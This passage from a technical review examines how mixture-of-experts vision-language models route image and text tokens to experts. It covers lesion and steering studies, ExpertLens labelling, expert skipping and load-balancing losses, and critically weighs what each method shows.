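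Tong and colleagues' other test avoids this problem. The model generates an image by removing noise in steps. They divided this process into ten stages and measured how much each expert's selection rate varied between them. For most experts the standard deviation was about 15% of the mean, so the model used largely the same experts throughout, rather than some for the rough early steps and others for fine detail.

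### What draws a token to an image expert

A text share does not show whether the router responds to the visual content of image tokens or to something more superficial that images have and sentences lack. Ge and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. The model receives ASCII art as text, but the characters depict a shape. If the vision-exclusive experts responded to shapes in any format, ASCII art should reach them more often than a caption of the same object does.

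ASCII art is sent to these experts at 0.8 to 1.2 times the uniform rate in the three models, well above the rate for captions. Ge and colleagues shuffled the characters within each line, which destroys the picture but keeps the characters, and the routing stayed almost the same. The divergence between intact and shuffled art was 0.011 to 0.014 bits, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 bits between ASCII art and any other kind of text. So the experts were responding to runs of characters that do not form language, and the depicted shape had no visible effect.

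Qwen3-VL hardly recognises ASCII art, which limits what the control can prove. Given four options, it chose the right one for 31.7% of the intact pictures, where guessing would give 25%. A model that could read the pictures might route them differently from scrambled ones. The control does show that ASCII art reaching these experts is not enough to conclude that they process shapes.

Within real images, a patch's content has some effect on which experts it is sent to. Ge and colleagues mapped 427,000 image tokens back to their patches and found that patches with more detail were sent to the vision-exclusive experts more often. In a test with small target objects, patches on the target were sent to these experts at 2.7 times the rate expected under uniform routing, and background patches at 2.3 times. Routing to the experts that both modalities use rose with detail in the same way.

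### Subjects, objects and parts of speech

Marsili and colleagues make a stronger claim, that experts also divide by subject. Their first evidence concerns the vectors that the router receives. They took image tokens from 12 datasets and labelled each token with its dataset, its average colour or its place in the image. They labelled text tokens from 12 other datasets with the dataset or the part of speech. For each of $N$ tokens they found the $k$ tokens with the closest vectors and calculated how many had the same label:

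$$P_k = \frac{1}{Nk} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbb{1}[y_j = y_i]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of token $i$, and $y$ is the label. With 12 groups of equal size, chance alone would give a purity of about 8%.

Image tokens clustered best by dataset, well ahead of colour and position. Text tokens clustered best by part of speech, so a noun from a legal question tends to be closer to a noun from a medical question than to a verb from its own sentence. The contrast was smaller when the groups were three broader subjects (medicine, mathematics, and satellite or aerial images), with two datasets for each. Images still clustered best by subject, but part of speech was only narrowly ahead for text.

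Colour and position are not the only other possible explanations for the clusters. Microscope slides share textures and a degree of sharpness that diagrams lack, and these could produce the clusters without any representation of medicine. Purity also rises if the sample contains several patches from one image, because those patches resemble each other. The measure also describes the vectors rather than which experts the router selects. A router gives similar scores to similar vectors, so the clusters make routing by subject possible, but they don't show that it happens.

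A second test compared the selected experts directly, within a single dataset of 200 kinds of object. For each kind, Marsili and colleagues took 100 images and kept the experts that were active in at least 60% of them. They measured how much the expert sets overlapped for each of the 19,900 pairs of kinds, adjusting for how much each kind overlaps with the others. They compared this overlap with the distance between the two words in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy of concepts. Kinds further apart in meaning tended to share fewer experts, with correlations of −0.38 in Qwen3-VL, −0.35 in Kimi-VL and −0.34 in Gemma-4.

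A correlation of −0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in overlap, so most of it has other causes. Things with related meanings also tend to look alike, so appearance could explain some of the correlation. Marsili and colleagues found that related pairs that differ in appearance, such as jellyfish and sea slugs or tabby cats and golden retrievers, still shared more experts than unrelated pairs. This is some evidence against that explanation, but even cats and dogs share visual features such as fur. The comparison also covered only five related pairs, and some of these, such as trains and freight cars, do look alike. A stronger test would hold visual similarity constant across all 19,900 pairs.

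### ExpertLens

All the methods so far need example inputs. ExpertLens, the method by which Marsili and colleagues label experts from the router's weights, needs none. Row $w_i$ of the router's weight matrix sets the score of expert $i$, so tokens whose vectors point in the direction of $w_i$ go to that expert. The model's last layer already contains a matrix $U$ that turns any vector of this length into a score for each item in the vocabulary. ExpertLens applies $U$ to the router's vector instead of a token's:

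$$z_i = U w_i, \qquad S_{\text{EL}}^{(i)}(d) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{v \in \mathrm{Top}_M(z_i)} \mathrm{Rel}(v, d)$$

$\mathrm{Top}_M(z_i)$ is the set of the $M$ highest-scoring vocabulary items, and $\mathrm{Rel}(v,d)$ is 1 if a language model judges that item $v$ belongs to subject $d$ and 0 otherwise. Marsili and colleagues use ten items and accept a label when at least nine of them fit it.

In layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, this yields 23 experts for medicine, 44 for mathematics and 34 for remote sensing (satellite and aerial images). When Marsili and colleagues ran six datasets through the model, each group was most active on its own subject, though the mathematics group matched less well on text tokens. The pattern broadly held in the other layers. The grouping predicted routing from the weights alone, and this is the best evidence in the paper that subject affects which experts run.

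The labels are uneven, though. ExpertLens assigns 2,768 experts to mathematics, or 45% of all experts in the model. The labelling model was instructed to count digits and mathematical symbols as mathematics, and Marsili and colleagues list "1", "(" and "=" among the doubtful cases. Many of the "mathematics" experts may simply handle numbers and punctuation, which occur in every subject.

Marsili and colleagues then used the labels to decide which experts to train further. They trained Qwen3-VL on 4,000 examples from each subject in turn, updating the selected experts along with the router, the attention projections and the output layer. As a control, they trained the same number of randomly chosen experts. They also compared the method with LoRA, a common lightweight method that trains small added matrices. The table gives accuracy on each subject right after training on it.

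| What they trained | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| Experts chosen by ExpertLens | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| Experts chosen at random | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| LoRA | 55.8% | 52.0% | 49.4% |

ExpertLens matched full training in a quarter of the time, which is useful whatever its labels mean. The results are mixed as evidence about the labels. In another control, Marsili and colleagues chose experts at random from those that ExpertLens had not selected. This did worse than ExpertLens on medicine and remote sensing, as expected if the labels were right, but equally well on mathematics, even though none of the chosen experts was labelled as mathematical. The ordinary random set, in which about 45% of experts would carry the mathematics label by chance, scored lower on mathematics than both. The label evidently does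 not identify the experts that a model needs to learn mathematics.

Choosing the experts that a subject's examples activate most often also worked about as well as ExpertLens, averaging 56.0% after all three stages against 56.5%. Much of the gain depended on training parts of the model outside the experts. When Marsili and colleagues trained only the selected experts, accuracy on mathematics was 52.2%, and training the router as well raised it to 63.4%.

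### Modality without task

*MoTE* (2025), by contrast, suggests that experts do not specialise by subject. Its model has one shared expert per layer that processes every token, and four routed experts, from which a router picks one for each token. The routed experts' weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1 to save memory. Text and image tokens again took different routes. For example, one expert was often active for image tokens in the first layer and the last five. But the routing distributions were similar across seven benchmarks of charts, documents, diagrams and general questions, and *MoTE* concludes that its experts specialise by modality and not by task.

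These findings are more compatible than they seem. The seven benchmarks include no pathology slides or satellite images, the kinds of material that separated most clearly in Qwen3-VL. The number of experts also matters. A router that picks one of four experts has four possible choices per layer, while one that picks 8 of 128 has about 1.4 trillion. If four experts are already divided between images and text, little room remains for finer distinctions. A router could also distinguish subjects without distinguishing tasks. It could send X-rays and street maps to different experts, but treat an X-ray identically whether the task was to describe it or to answer a question about it. Tong and colleagues' comparison of drawing with captioning is consistent with this.

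### The dispute over language models

Researchers who study text-only models have argued for longer about whether routing follows meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, used pairs of sentences that contain the same word, in the same sense or in two different senses. They counted the experts that the word activated in both sentences and corrected for chance:

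$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

In a layer that picks 8 of 128 experts, two random choices share 0.5 experts on average. If a word activates five of the same experts in two sentences, the overlap score is (5 − 0.5)/(8 − 0.5), or 0.6. In every model tested, overlap was lower when the word had a different sense in each sentence (p < 0.001), and the difference was larger in the middle layers. Spelling cannot explain the result because the word stays the same, but the surrounding topic might, since a word's different senses usually come up in different kinds of text.

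*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a far stronger effect, with 86% of a token's experts changing with its context. Each expert in its model is extremely small, a rank-one matrix that can write in only one direction. Such narrow experts can be expected to change more often, so the 86% figure is not a reliable estimate for models like Qwen3-VL.

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined three models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and found that a small group of experts, a "standing committee", took most of the routing weight whatever the subject. The committee seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while experts outside it dealt with knowledge of particular subjects. Some experts may therefore specialise by subject, but they receive a minority of the weight. This is consistent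 with the finding that text vectors group by part of speech.

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) accept that experts specialise but object to the labels given to them. They argue that experts have to receive different inputs, or they would become copies of each other and waste parameters. But a router divides inputs according to the geometry of the model's vectors, and there is no reason to expect that geometry to follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

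The router's mathematics supports them on the first point. An expert's score is a product of two vectors, so tokens with nearly equal vectors must get nearly equal scores, whatever they mean to a reader. Routing by meaning therefore occurs where the model has already placed different meanings in different regions. This is compatible with the word-sense result, and the dispute becomes one about how closely a model's geometry matches a given set of human labels at a given layer. The match appears to be fairly good for images and subjects but is weaker for text and subjects.

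Measurements of which experts receive which tokens cannot be checked against a known correct answer. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that experts learn well-defined clusters in synthetic data, but that the domains in a typical training mix are unknown and it is unclear whether findings from synthetic data carry over to real language. It proposes studying small models on data with known divisions.

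### What the record leaves out

The router chooses among the experts in a layer without using the experts' own weights. Marsili and colleagues found medical experts in layer 18, including expert 121, which responds most to medical images. If an engineer replaced that expert's weights with random numbers and ran the same images again, the routing record for layer 18 would not change. ExpertLens would still label the expert medical, because it also uses only the router's weights.

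An expert that has received tissue slides throughout training has probably adapted to them. It might now detect abnormal cells, sharpen edges or rescale the vector for the next layer, and each of these would call for a quite different explanation of a diagnosis. The routing record doesn't show which of these the expert does, so finding out requires examining its output.

The record also covers only the experts that ran, so it cannot show whether the model would have given the same answer using others. Removing Qwen3-VL's vision-exclusive experts reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that the answer might have been the same if the router had sent a token to its ninth choice instead of its eighth.

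## What happens when experts are removed or rerouted

To test whether a model could have answered with other experts, researchers can remove some and ask the same questions again. Ge and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma-4 in a recent preprint. Removing the vision-exclusive experts did little or no measurable harm to any of the three models. Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL still answered most questions about pictures even with every routed expert removed at image positions.

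### How the lesions work

Ge and colleagues used routing records to choose which experts to remove. One set consists of the vision-exclusive experts, which are those that pass the ten-to-one test. Qwen3-VL has 727 of them.

For a closer comparison, Ge and colleagues took the 16 experts in each layer that image tokens select most, 768 in all for Qwen3-VL. Of these, 344 are vision-exclusive, and the other 424, which they call dual-use, also process text. The two groups receive nearly equal shares of the image-token selections (16.5% and 17.7%), so a difference between the effects of the two lesions can't be due to one group handling more of the image. The dual-use label is broad and includes even experts that image tokens select nine times as often as text tokens do.

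Most of the lesions re-route tokens to their next-best experts, while others keep the routing and zero the chosen experts' outputs. A scoped lesion does either of these at only one kind of position. If $R$ is the set of experts to remove and $r_e(p)$ is the router's score for expert $e$ at position $p$, a scoped re-routing lesion changes the scores to

$$r'_e(p) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } e \in R \text{ and } p \text{ is in the scope} \\ r_e(p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

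The scope is either the image positions or the text positions. Text positions include the question, the markers around the image and every token of the model's answer.

As a control for the vision-exclusive lesions, Ge and colleagues removed the same number of experts from each layer at random, drawing them from outside the lesioned set. They used five main tests of 120 questions each:

- POPE asks whether an object is in the picture.
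- MMVP uses pairs of images that a common vision encoder confuses.
- V* asks about small objects.
- ZoomBench asks about fine details in high-resolution images.
- TextVQA asks about writing in a scene.

Three harder image tests have 100 to 120 questions each, and ARC-Easy measures accuracy on questions without images.

On a 120-question test, one changed answer moves the score by 0.8 percentage points. Suppose a lesion changes the result on one question in ten, with gains and losses equally likely. Over the 600 questions of the five main tests, sampling error alone could move the average by about 2.5 points in either direction. A measured loss of one point is therefore compatible with no loss or with a loss of about three points.

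### Removing the vision-exclusive experts

The table gives Qwen3-VL's accuracy in percent after re-routing lesions at all positions. The random row averages five draws, except on TextVQA, where it uses one.

| Experts removed | POPE | MMVP | V* | ZoomBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.5 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 55.0 | 83.3 |
| 727 vision-exclusive | 92.5 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 53.3 | 83.9 |
| 727 random | 92.2 | 79.3 | 77.8 | 50.2 | 83.6 |
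| 344 vision-exclusive, among the most used | 92.5 | 79.2 | 82.5 | 49.2 | 86.9 |
| 424 dual-use | 54.2 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.6 |

Removing all 727 vision-exclusive experts lowers the average score by less than one point. Zeroing their outputs and re-routing give similar results. Removing random sets of experts lowers the score more, by 2.4 points on average, probably because those sets include some experts that the model needs for text.

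The vision-exclusive experts receive a quarter of all image-token selections, yet removing them lowers scores about as little as removing the 727 least-used experts, which hardly ever run. The two sets don't overlap, and together they make up 24% of all experts. Removing both lowers scores by at most 5 points on any test, while removing a random set of the same size lowers the V* score by 11.6 points.

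Kimi-VL and Gemma-4 give similar results. Removing Kimi-VL's 144 vision-exclusive experts raises its average score by 1.8 points, while removing a random set of experts raises it by 0.2. Removing Gemma-4's 123 vision-exclusive experts lowers its average score by 1.0 point, the same as removing a random set. Gemma-4's only loss with a confidence interval that excludes zero is 5.8 points on MMVP. With this many tests and three models, one such result could easily arise by chance.

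### Where the dual-use experts matter

Removing the 424 dual-use experts from Qwen3-VL lowers its scores on all eight image tests by an average of 31.5 points. The model scores 54.2% on POPE, a yes-or-no test where random guessing would score about 50%. Yet this ablation removes fewer experts than the vision-exclusive one, and the experts it removes receive a smaller share of image tokens.

Barring the 424 experts only at image positions lowers the model's score on picture tasks by 1.0 point, while barring them only at text positions lowers it by 30.0. Barring them only at text positions also lowers the score on ARC-Easy, which has no images, by 22 points. The model has therefore lost something it needs for questions in general, such as the ability to understand the question or form an answer, and its lower scores on pictures follow from that.

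How often text tokens select an expert is also a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. Ge and colleagues barred, at text positions, the 737 experts that image and text tokens both select at or above the uniform rate. Scores on the five main tests fell by 12.8 points, compared with 34.8 when they barred the 424 dual-use experts. The larger set should include nearly every dual-use expert that text tokens select at or above the uniform rate, so much of the additional damage probably comes from dual-use experts that text tokens select less often. A few of these experts may account for most of the damage, but barring the whole set at once can't show whether they do.

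Only Qwen3-VL shows a sharp contrast between text and image positions. Blocking Kimi-VL's 159 dual-use experts lowers performance on the five main tests by 1.3 points at either kind of position. In Gemma-4, the same kind of lesion lowers performance by 6.2 points at image positions and 10.2 at text positions.

### Silencing every routed expert

Ge and colleagues then zeroed the output of every routed expert at one kind of position. The table gives the changes in points.

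| Model | Image positions, five-test average | Image positions, TextVQA only | Text positions, five-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | −3.0 | −11.7 | −45.0 |
| Kimi-VL | −2.0 | −16.7 | −37.2 |
| Gemma-4 | −25.5 | −55.0 | −37.0 |

The losses at text positions show that the models have largely stopped working. Qwen3-VL's score on ARC-Easy falls from 98.5% to 26.0%, about the same as guessing among four options. The losses are therefore not evidence that visual ability in particular depends on the experts at text positions.

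The small losses at image positions in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL are more revealing. In Qwen3-VL, this lesion leaves only attention to update the vectors at those positions, so the vision encoder and attention evidently provide most of the general description of the picture that the text positions use.

Reading text in images is the exception in all three models. In Qwen3-VL, the lesion lowers scores by 11.7 points on both TextVQA and MME-RealWorld-Lite, a harder test that also includes text in images. No other image test score falls by more than 2.5 points. But when Ge and colleagues barred only the 32 most-used experts per layer at image positions, which sent half of the image-token selections to other experts, Qwen3-VL's TextVQA score did not fall. Reading text in images seems to require some expert at the image positions, but not a particular one.

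Gemma-4 depends on its image-position experts for much more than reading. Silencing them lowers its score by 30.8 points on MMVP and 18.3 on POPE. This is surprising because only the routed experts are silenced, and Gemma-4 still has a dense network running at every image position. Kimi-VL also keeps some feed-forward computation at those positions, from its two shared experts, while Qwen3-VL keeps none.

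Ge and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they rule out one possible cause, that Gemma-4 depends on its experts because it sends image tokens to so few of them. Kimi-VL's routing becomes just as narrow without the bias that balances the load on its experts, and silencing them at image positions then lowers the score by only 3.8 points. Another possible cause is image compression. Gemma-4 represents an image with at most 280 tokens, compared with 1,280 for Qwen3-VL and 1,024 for Kimi-VL, so each token has to represent more of the picture. Varying the number of tokens per image within one model would test this. Even in Gemma-4, barring only the vision-exclusive experts at image positions lowers the score by just 0.8 points.

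### Dispensable experts that still do something

A model might do well without an expert if the expert receives only blank background or if its output is close to zero, so Ge and colleagues checked for both. In the routing records, vision-exclusive experts receive detailed patches at least as readily as plain ones. Their outputs are also of ordinary size. On image tokens in Qwen3-VL, the ratio of an expert's output vector length to its input vector length averages 0.175 for vision-exclusive experts, 0.191 for dual-use experts and 0.164 for all experts.

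Ge and colleagues also used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare each expert's output with the MoE layer's total output. The vision-exclusive experts average 0.074, compared with 0.050 for all experts, so their outputs are no less aligned with the total than the average expert's. They are also not copies of one another, since their outputs are no more similar to each other than those of arbitrary experts.

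Ge and colleagues attribute the small losses to degeneracy, in which components that are not identical can support the same function. In a brain, degeneracy can explain why damage to a region that is active during a task causes no deficit. Similarly, one expert may compute something different from another and still support the same answer.

The re-routing lesions fit this description well, because each token goes to substitute experts and accuracy hardly changes. The zeroing lesions need another explanation. When Ge and colleagues zero out every routed expert at Qwen3-VL's image positions, no substitutes remain there, yet the model loses only 3 points. Either other parts of the model, such as attention or the experts at text positions, make up for the missing computation, or these tests don't require it.

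These two explanations have different consequences for interpretability. If another component takes over only after the lesion, the vision-exclusive experts may well have contributed to the intact model's answer. If the tests never required their computation, crediting them with the answer would be wrong. Accuracy after a lesion is the same in both cases, but one could distinguish them by tracking how the vectors in later layers change after the lesion and whether other components begin to contribute more.

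The averages may also hide exceptions. On one V* question that Ge and colleagues examined, the intact model chose the right answer with a probability of 1.00. It still answered correctly without the 727 vision-exclusive experts, but answered wrongly without the 424 dual-use experts. The vision-exclusive experts could still be decisive for unusual inputs, such as a rare kind of microscope slide, but the tests contain few specialist images, so they provide little information about such cases.

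### Whether the lesions undermine ExpertLens

Ge and colleagues conclude that developers should use lesions, not routing, to select experts for fine-tuning, and they name Marsili and colleagues' ExpertLens as a method that relies on routing. They also removed the 462 experts with the lowest text share in Qwen3-VL, because Marsili and colleagues had counted 462 strongly image-leaning experts. No test score changed by more than 2 points.

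This is evidence against treating image-leaning experts as the source of the model's visual ability. It has less bearing on ExpertLens, which selects experts by subject. In Qwen3-VL, ExpertLens selects 1,103 experts for medicine and 1,290 for remote sensing. The lesions did not target either group. A direct test would be to remove the medical experts and compare the damage on medical questions with the damage on other subjects.

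Even if the model could do without its medical experts, they might still be the right ones to train. Removing an expert shows how much the current model depends on it, but not how much the expert could learn from fine-tuning. An expert that receives many tissue slides but contributes little to current answers may still be able to learn about tissue, and the router already sends it relevant inputs.

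Marsili and colleagues found that choosing experts with ExpertLens helped somewhat in Kimi-VL as well as in Qwen3-VL. When they trained Kimi-VL on mathematics, medicine and remote sensing in turn, training the chosen experts gave an average score of 48.0% across the three subjects, compared with 45.0% for the same number of random experts and 47.4% for the full model. Most of the advantage over random choice was in medicine, where the chosen experts scored 51.4% and the random ones 46.5%. So the choice of which experts to train can matter even in a model that tolerates the removal of many of them. Lesioning the chosen experts before and after training would show whether the model had stored its new abilities in them.

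### Skipping experts for image tokens

If image tokens need little expert computation, a model should be able to skip much of it and run faster. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MoDES*, developed a method for this that needs no further training. The router picks its usual experts for each token, and the method then gives each of them an importance score,

$$s_i^{(l)} = \alpha^{(l)} \pi_i^{(l)}$$

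Here $\pi_i^{(l)}$ is the probability that the router in layer $l$ gives to expert $i$, and $\alpha^{(l)}$ measures how much the model's output changes when the experts in that layer don't run. The model skips every expert whose score falls below a threshold. Text and image tokens have separate thresholds. A search finds the thresholds that keep the outputs as close as possible to the originals for a given amount of skipping.

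In Qwen3-VL, the method skipped 88% of the expert computations and kept an average of 97.33% of the original performance across 13 image and video benchmarks. Running one expert per token instead of eight, which skips about as many computations, kept only 60.11%. The method skipped far more experts for image tokens than for text tokens.

Skipping 88% of the expert computations is less drastic than it sounds, because most of the tokens come from images. Ge and colleagues' prompts had 18 image tokens for every text token. At that ratio, skipping 93% of the expert computations for image tokens and none for text tokens would skip 88% overall. This fits the small loss Ge and colleagues measured when they silenced all the experts at Qwen3-VL's image positions.

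Qwen3-VL's largest relative loss was on ChartQA, which requires reading labels and values in charts. Its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 78.8% on ChartQA, but only from 86.6% to 85.6% on MMBench, a general test. This is consistent with the special role of reading in the lesion study, though reading doesn't account for all the losses, since image caption scores fell by almost as large a share.

Huang and colleagues also suggest why so much skipping is possible. In Kimi-VL, feed-forward layers change the vectors of image tokens less than those of text tokens. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' finding that vision-exclusive experts have outputs of ordinary size, because they compared experts with other experts on the same image tokens. Experts of every kind could have a smaller effect at image positions than at text positions.

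The two studies remove experts by different rules. Huang and colleagues keep the highest-scoring experts, so their results show how few experts an image token needs. The re-routing study removes experts that image tokens use heavily, to test whether particular experts matter.

### Steering tokens towards reasoning experts

Some models appear to improve when developers change their routing, which is surprising if the choice of expert matters so little at image positions. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied models that solve a mathematics problem given as text but fail when the same problem appears as an image. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, Qwen3-VL solved 92.8% as text and between 87.4% and 89.0% as images, depending on how Xu and colleagues drew them. In about 70% of the cases where only the image version failed, the model had read the problem correctly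 and then reasoned wrongly.

They first tested whether Qwen3-VL represents the contents of images in a form that its text processing can use. Given a picture of the digit 3 followed by "+ 2 =", they subtracted the vector for "3" from the image positions and added the vector for another digit, with both vectors taken from text inputs. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer to match the new digit more than 90% of the time. At least for single digits, image and text share a representation, so the failures need another explanation.

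Xu and colleagues propose "routing distraction", the idea that images lead the router away from the experts needed for reasoning. To find these experts, they compared how often each expert was selected on school mathematics problems and on general instructions, and counted it as mathematical if its rate was more than 0.3 higher on the mathematics problems. In Qwen3-VL, most of these experts are in the middle layers. Routing in those layers differed more from the routing for text on the image versions where accuracy was lower, but there were only three versions to compare.

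In a stronger test, Xu and colleagues steered the model by raising the scores of the relevant experts while it worked on image problems. Soft steering adds a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of the layer's scores, which makes an expert more likely to run without forcing it to. Hard steering raises the scores to the layer's maximum. As a control, they applied the soft boost to the same number of random experts. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six benchmarks.

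| Model | No steering | Soft | Hard | Random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 28.65 | 31.01 | 29.38 | 27.84 |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.24 | 60.72 | 56.42 | 56.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.93 | 49.10 | 44.68 | 47.14 |

Soft steering helped on average in all three models, and boosting random experts did not. The gain also depended on how well the experts matched the task. On MathVerse, which includes geometry and graphs, boosting experts identified from MathVerse's own text problems raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 1.91 points, while boosting experts identified from simple arithmetic raised it by 0.25. This is some evidence that particular experts contribute to particular kinds of reasoning.

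But the gains are modest, and some may come from tuning. Xu and colleagues say they had to find the best layers and strengths by experiment for each combination of model and task. In Kimi-VL, steering the early and middle layers gave the reported gain of 2.36 points, but steering the middle layers alone gave 1.17. Some benchmarks are also small. Qwen3-VL's improvement on physics, from 75.58% to 76.74%, is one more correct answer out of 86.

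The steering also does not show that routing at image positions caused the failures. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results of hard steering in Llama 4 to disrupted routing throughout generation, so the boost also acted on the answer's tokens. Those are text positions, where the lesions showed that expert choice can matter a great deal. Steering might therefore improve the model's written reasoning without correcting any errors in how it processed the image. If steering raised accuracy by the same amount on the typed versions of the problems, distraction by images would be an unlikely explanation.

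The lesions don't refute routing distraction either. The problems drawn as images require the model to read text, and reading text is the only ability for which every model needs experts at image positions. Steering at image positions alone, and then at text positions alone, would test the hypothesis more directly. Xu and colleagues write that establishing strict causality would require more controlled interventions.

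### What experts add over a dense model

Models without experts can also process images and text separately. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied three dense vision-language models on five tasks, each posed with either an image or text, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version of a task, they searched for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and individual feed-forward neurons that is enough to perform it. They scored each component by its estimated effect on the answer, then kept the smallest set that preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer when they overwrote every other component with values from another question.

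On average, the image and text circuits for the same task shared only 18% of their components. After a correction for chance, overlap was close to zero at the positions that held the picture or the list, 12% at the positions of the question, and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The overlap for the question was low even though its words were the same in both versions.

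Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the image and text circuits. The components that processed the question after an image could replace those that processed it after a text with little loss of performance, and the same was true of the components that produced the answer. Different components could evidently perform the same function, so degeneracy also occurs in models without experts. Swapping the components at the data positions, which hold the picture or the list, reduced performance to the level of a random replacement.

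Computation at image positions affected accuracy in these dense models. Nikankin and colleagues copied the vectors at image positions from later layers into earlier ones and ran the model again. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 points, which closed about a third of the gap to the text versions. The gain may be somewhat inflated, since they chose the best-performing layers to copy from and to. The result is compatible with the small effect of silencing experts in Qwen3-VL, because silencing them left attention in place, while the copied vectors combined the results of attention and feed-forward layers.

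Dense models can also depend on particular parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six text-only models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the study identified the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

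Overwriting one task's neurons with the values from the alternative problem lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks from the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks from other domains. Disabling the neurons for a language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on the other domains. The separation was weaker for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points on other social reasoning tasks and by 2.0 points on the other domains.

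Overwriting a thousandth of the neurons in a dense model can do more damage than removing 12% of the experts in Qwen3-VL. The models and tests differ, but how the researchers chose the parts probably matters too. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on answers, while Ge and colleagues chose experts by how often tokens went to them. Removing the experts with the largest estimated effect on answers would show whether MoE models contain experts as selective as these neurons.

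Experts mainly make experiments on MoE models easier to run. The router's record requires no extra computation, while the circuit methods need gradients and carefully matched pairs of questions. An engineer can also skip a whole expert and save its computation, which is harder with neurons scattered across layers. These advantages don't make any particular expert necessary for an answer.

Dense and MoE models may also have different reasons for dividing their work. One theory in neuroscience is that brains use separate regions for separate tasks because keeping most neurons inactive saves energy. Han and colleagues argue that specialisation does not require this pressure, since the training of their dense models did not penalise the number of active neurons. Ge and colleagues reply that MoE models face a comparable pressure. Load balancing penalises a router for leaving experts unused, and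 when most tokens come from images, sending them to experts not needed for text is an easy way to keep every expert in use.

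## How training produces or enforces modality experts

Whether load balancing produces the image experts depends on what it rewards. The two commonly used balancing methods don't take modality into account.

### Two ways to balance the load

The older method adds a penalty to the training objective, called the Switch auxiliary loss after the Switch Transformer. Bo, Li and colleagues, in *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*, give it for a layer of $N$ experts as

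$$L_{\mathrm{bal}} = N \sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e P_e$$

where $f_e$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $e$, and $P_e$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, even use gives 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If one expert takes 70% of both quantities and the others 10% each, the loss is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. A count of selections has no usable gradient, so the penalty works through $P_e$ and pushes hardest against the busiest experts.

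The other method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, leaves the objective alone. Each expert has a bias $b_e$, which the router adds to the expert's score $s_e$ when it picks the top $k$. After every training step, the bias changes by a small fixed amount $u$:

$$T = \mathrm{Top}_k(s_e + b_e), \qquad b_e \leftarrow b_e + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar{c} - c_e)$$

Here $c_e$ is the number of tokens that expert $e$ has just received, and $\bar{c}$ is the average over the experts. An underused expert becomes slightly easier to select and an overloaded one slightly harder. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the weights on their outputs still come from $s_e$. Kimi-VL uses this method, while Qwen3-VL uses a Switch-type auxiliary loss.

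Suppose a layer with four experts receives 900 image tokens and 100 text tokens, so a balanced load is 250 tokens per expert. The router could send 225 image tokens and 25 text tokens to each expert. It could also send all the text and 150 image tokens to one expert, and 250 image tokens to each of the other three. Both assignments are balanced, but in the second, three experts process only image tokens. Balancing therefore allows experts to specialize by modality but doesn't require it. It also limits this specialization, because an expert that processed only text here would receive at most 100 of its 250 tokens.

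### LIMoE and the missing text tokens

This indifference to modality caused problems in an early multimodal mixture of experts. In *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer to turn images and captions into vectors, placing each image near its own caption. Image and text tokens share experts, but LIMoE encodes images and captions separately, so the two kinds of token never exchange information through attention.

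Each expert in LIMoE can process only a fixed number of tokens at a time, and the layer drops any excess, so those tokens get no output from the expert. The training data had 3 to 17 image tokens for every text token. With ordinary balancing losses, the router tended to send all the text to a single expert, which then overflowed. The overall load still looked balanced because the far more numerous image tokens were spread evenly. In one standard setup, a balancing loss could be within 0.5% of its minimum even with every text token dropped.

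Mustafa and colleagues added two losses that they calculate for each modality separately. Both use entropy, $H$, which is zero when a distribution puts everything on one expert and highest when it is even. For the $n_m$ tokens of modality $m$,

$$\Omega_{\mathrm{local}} = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m} H\big(p(\cdot \mid x_i)\big), \qquad \Omega_{\mathrm{global}} = \max\big(0,\; \tau - H(\bar{p}_m)\big)$$

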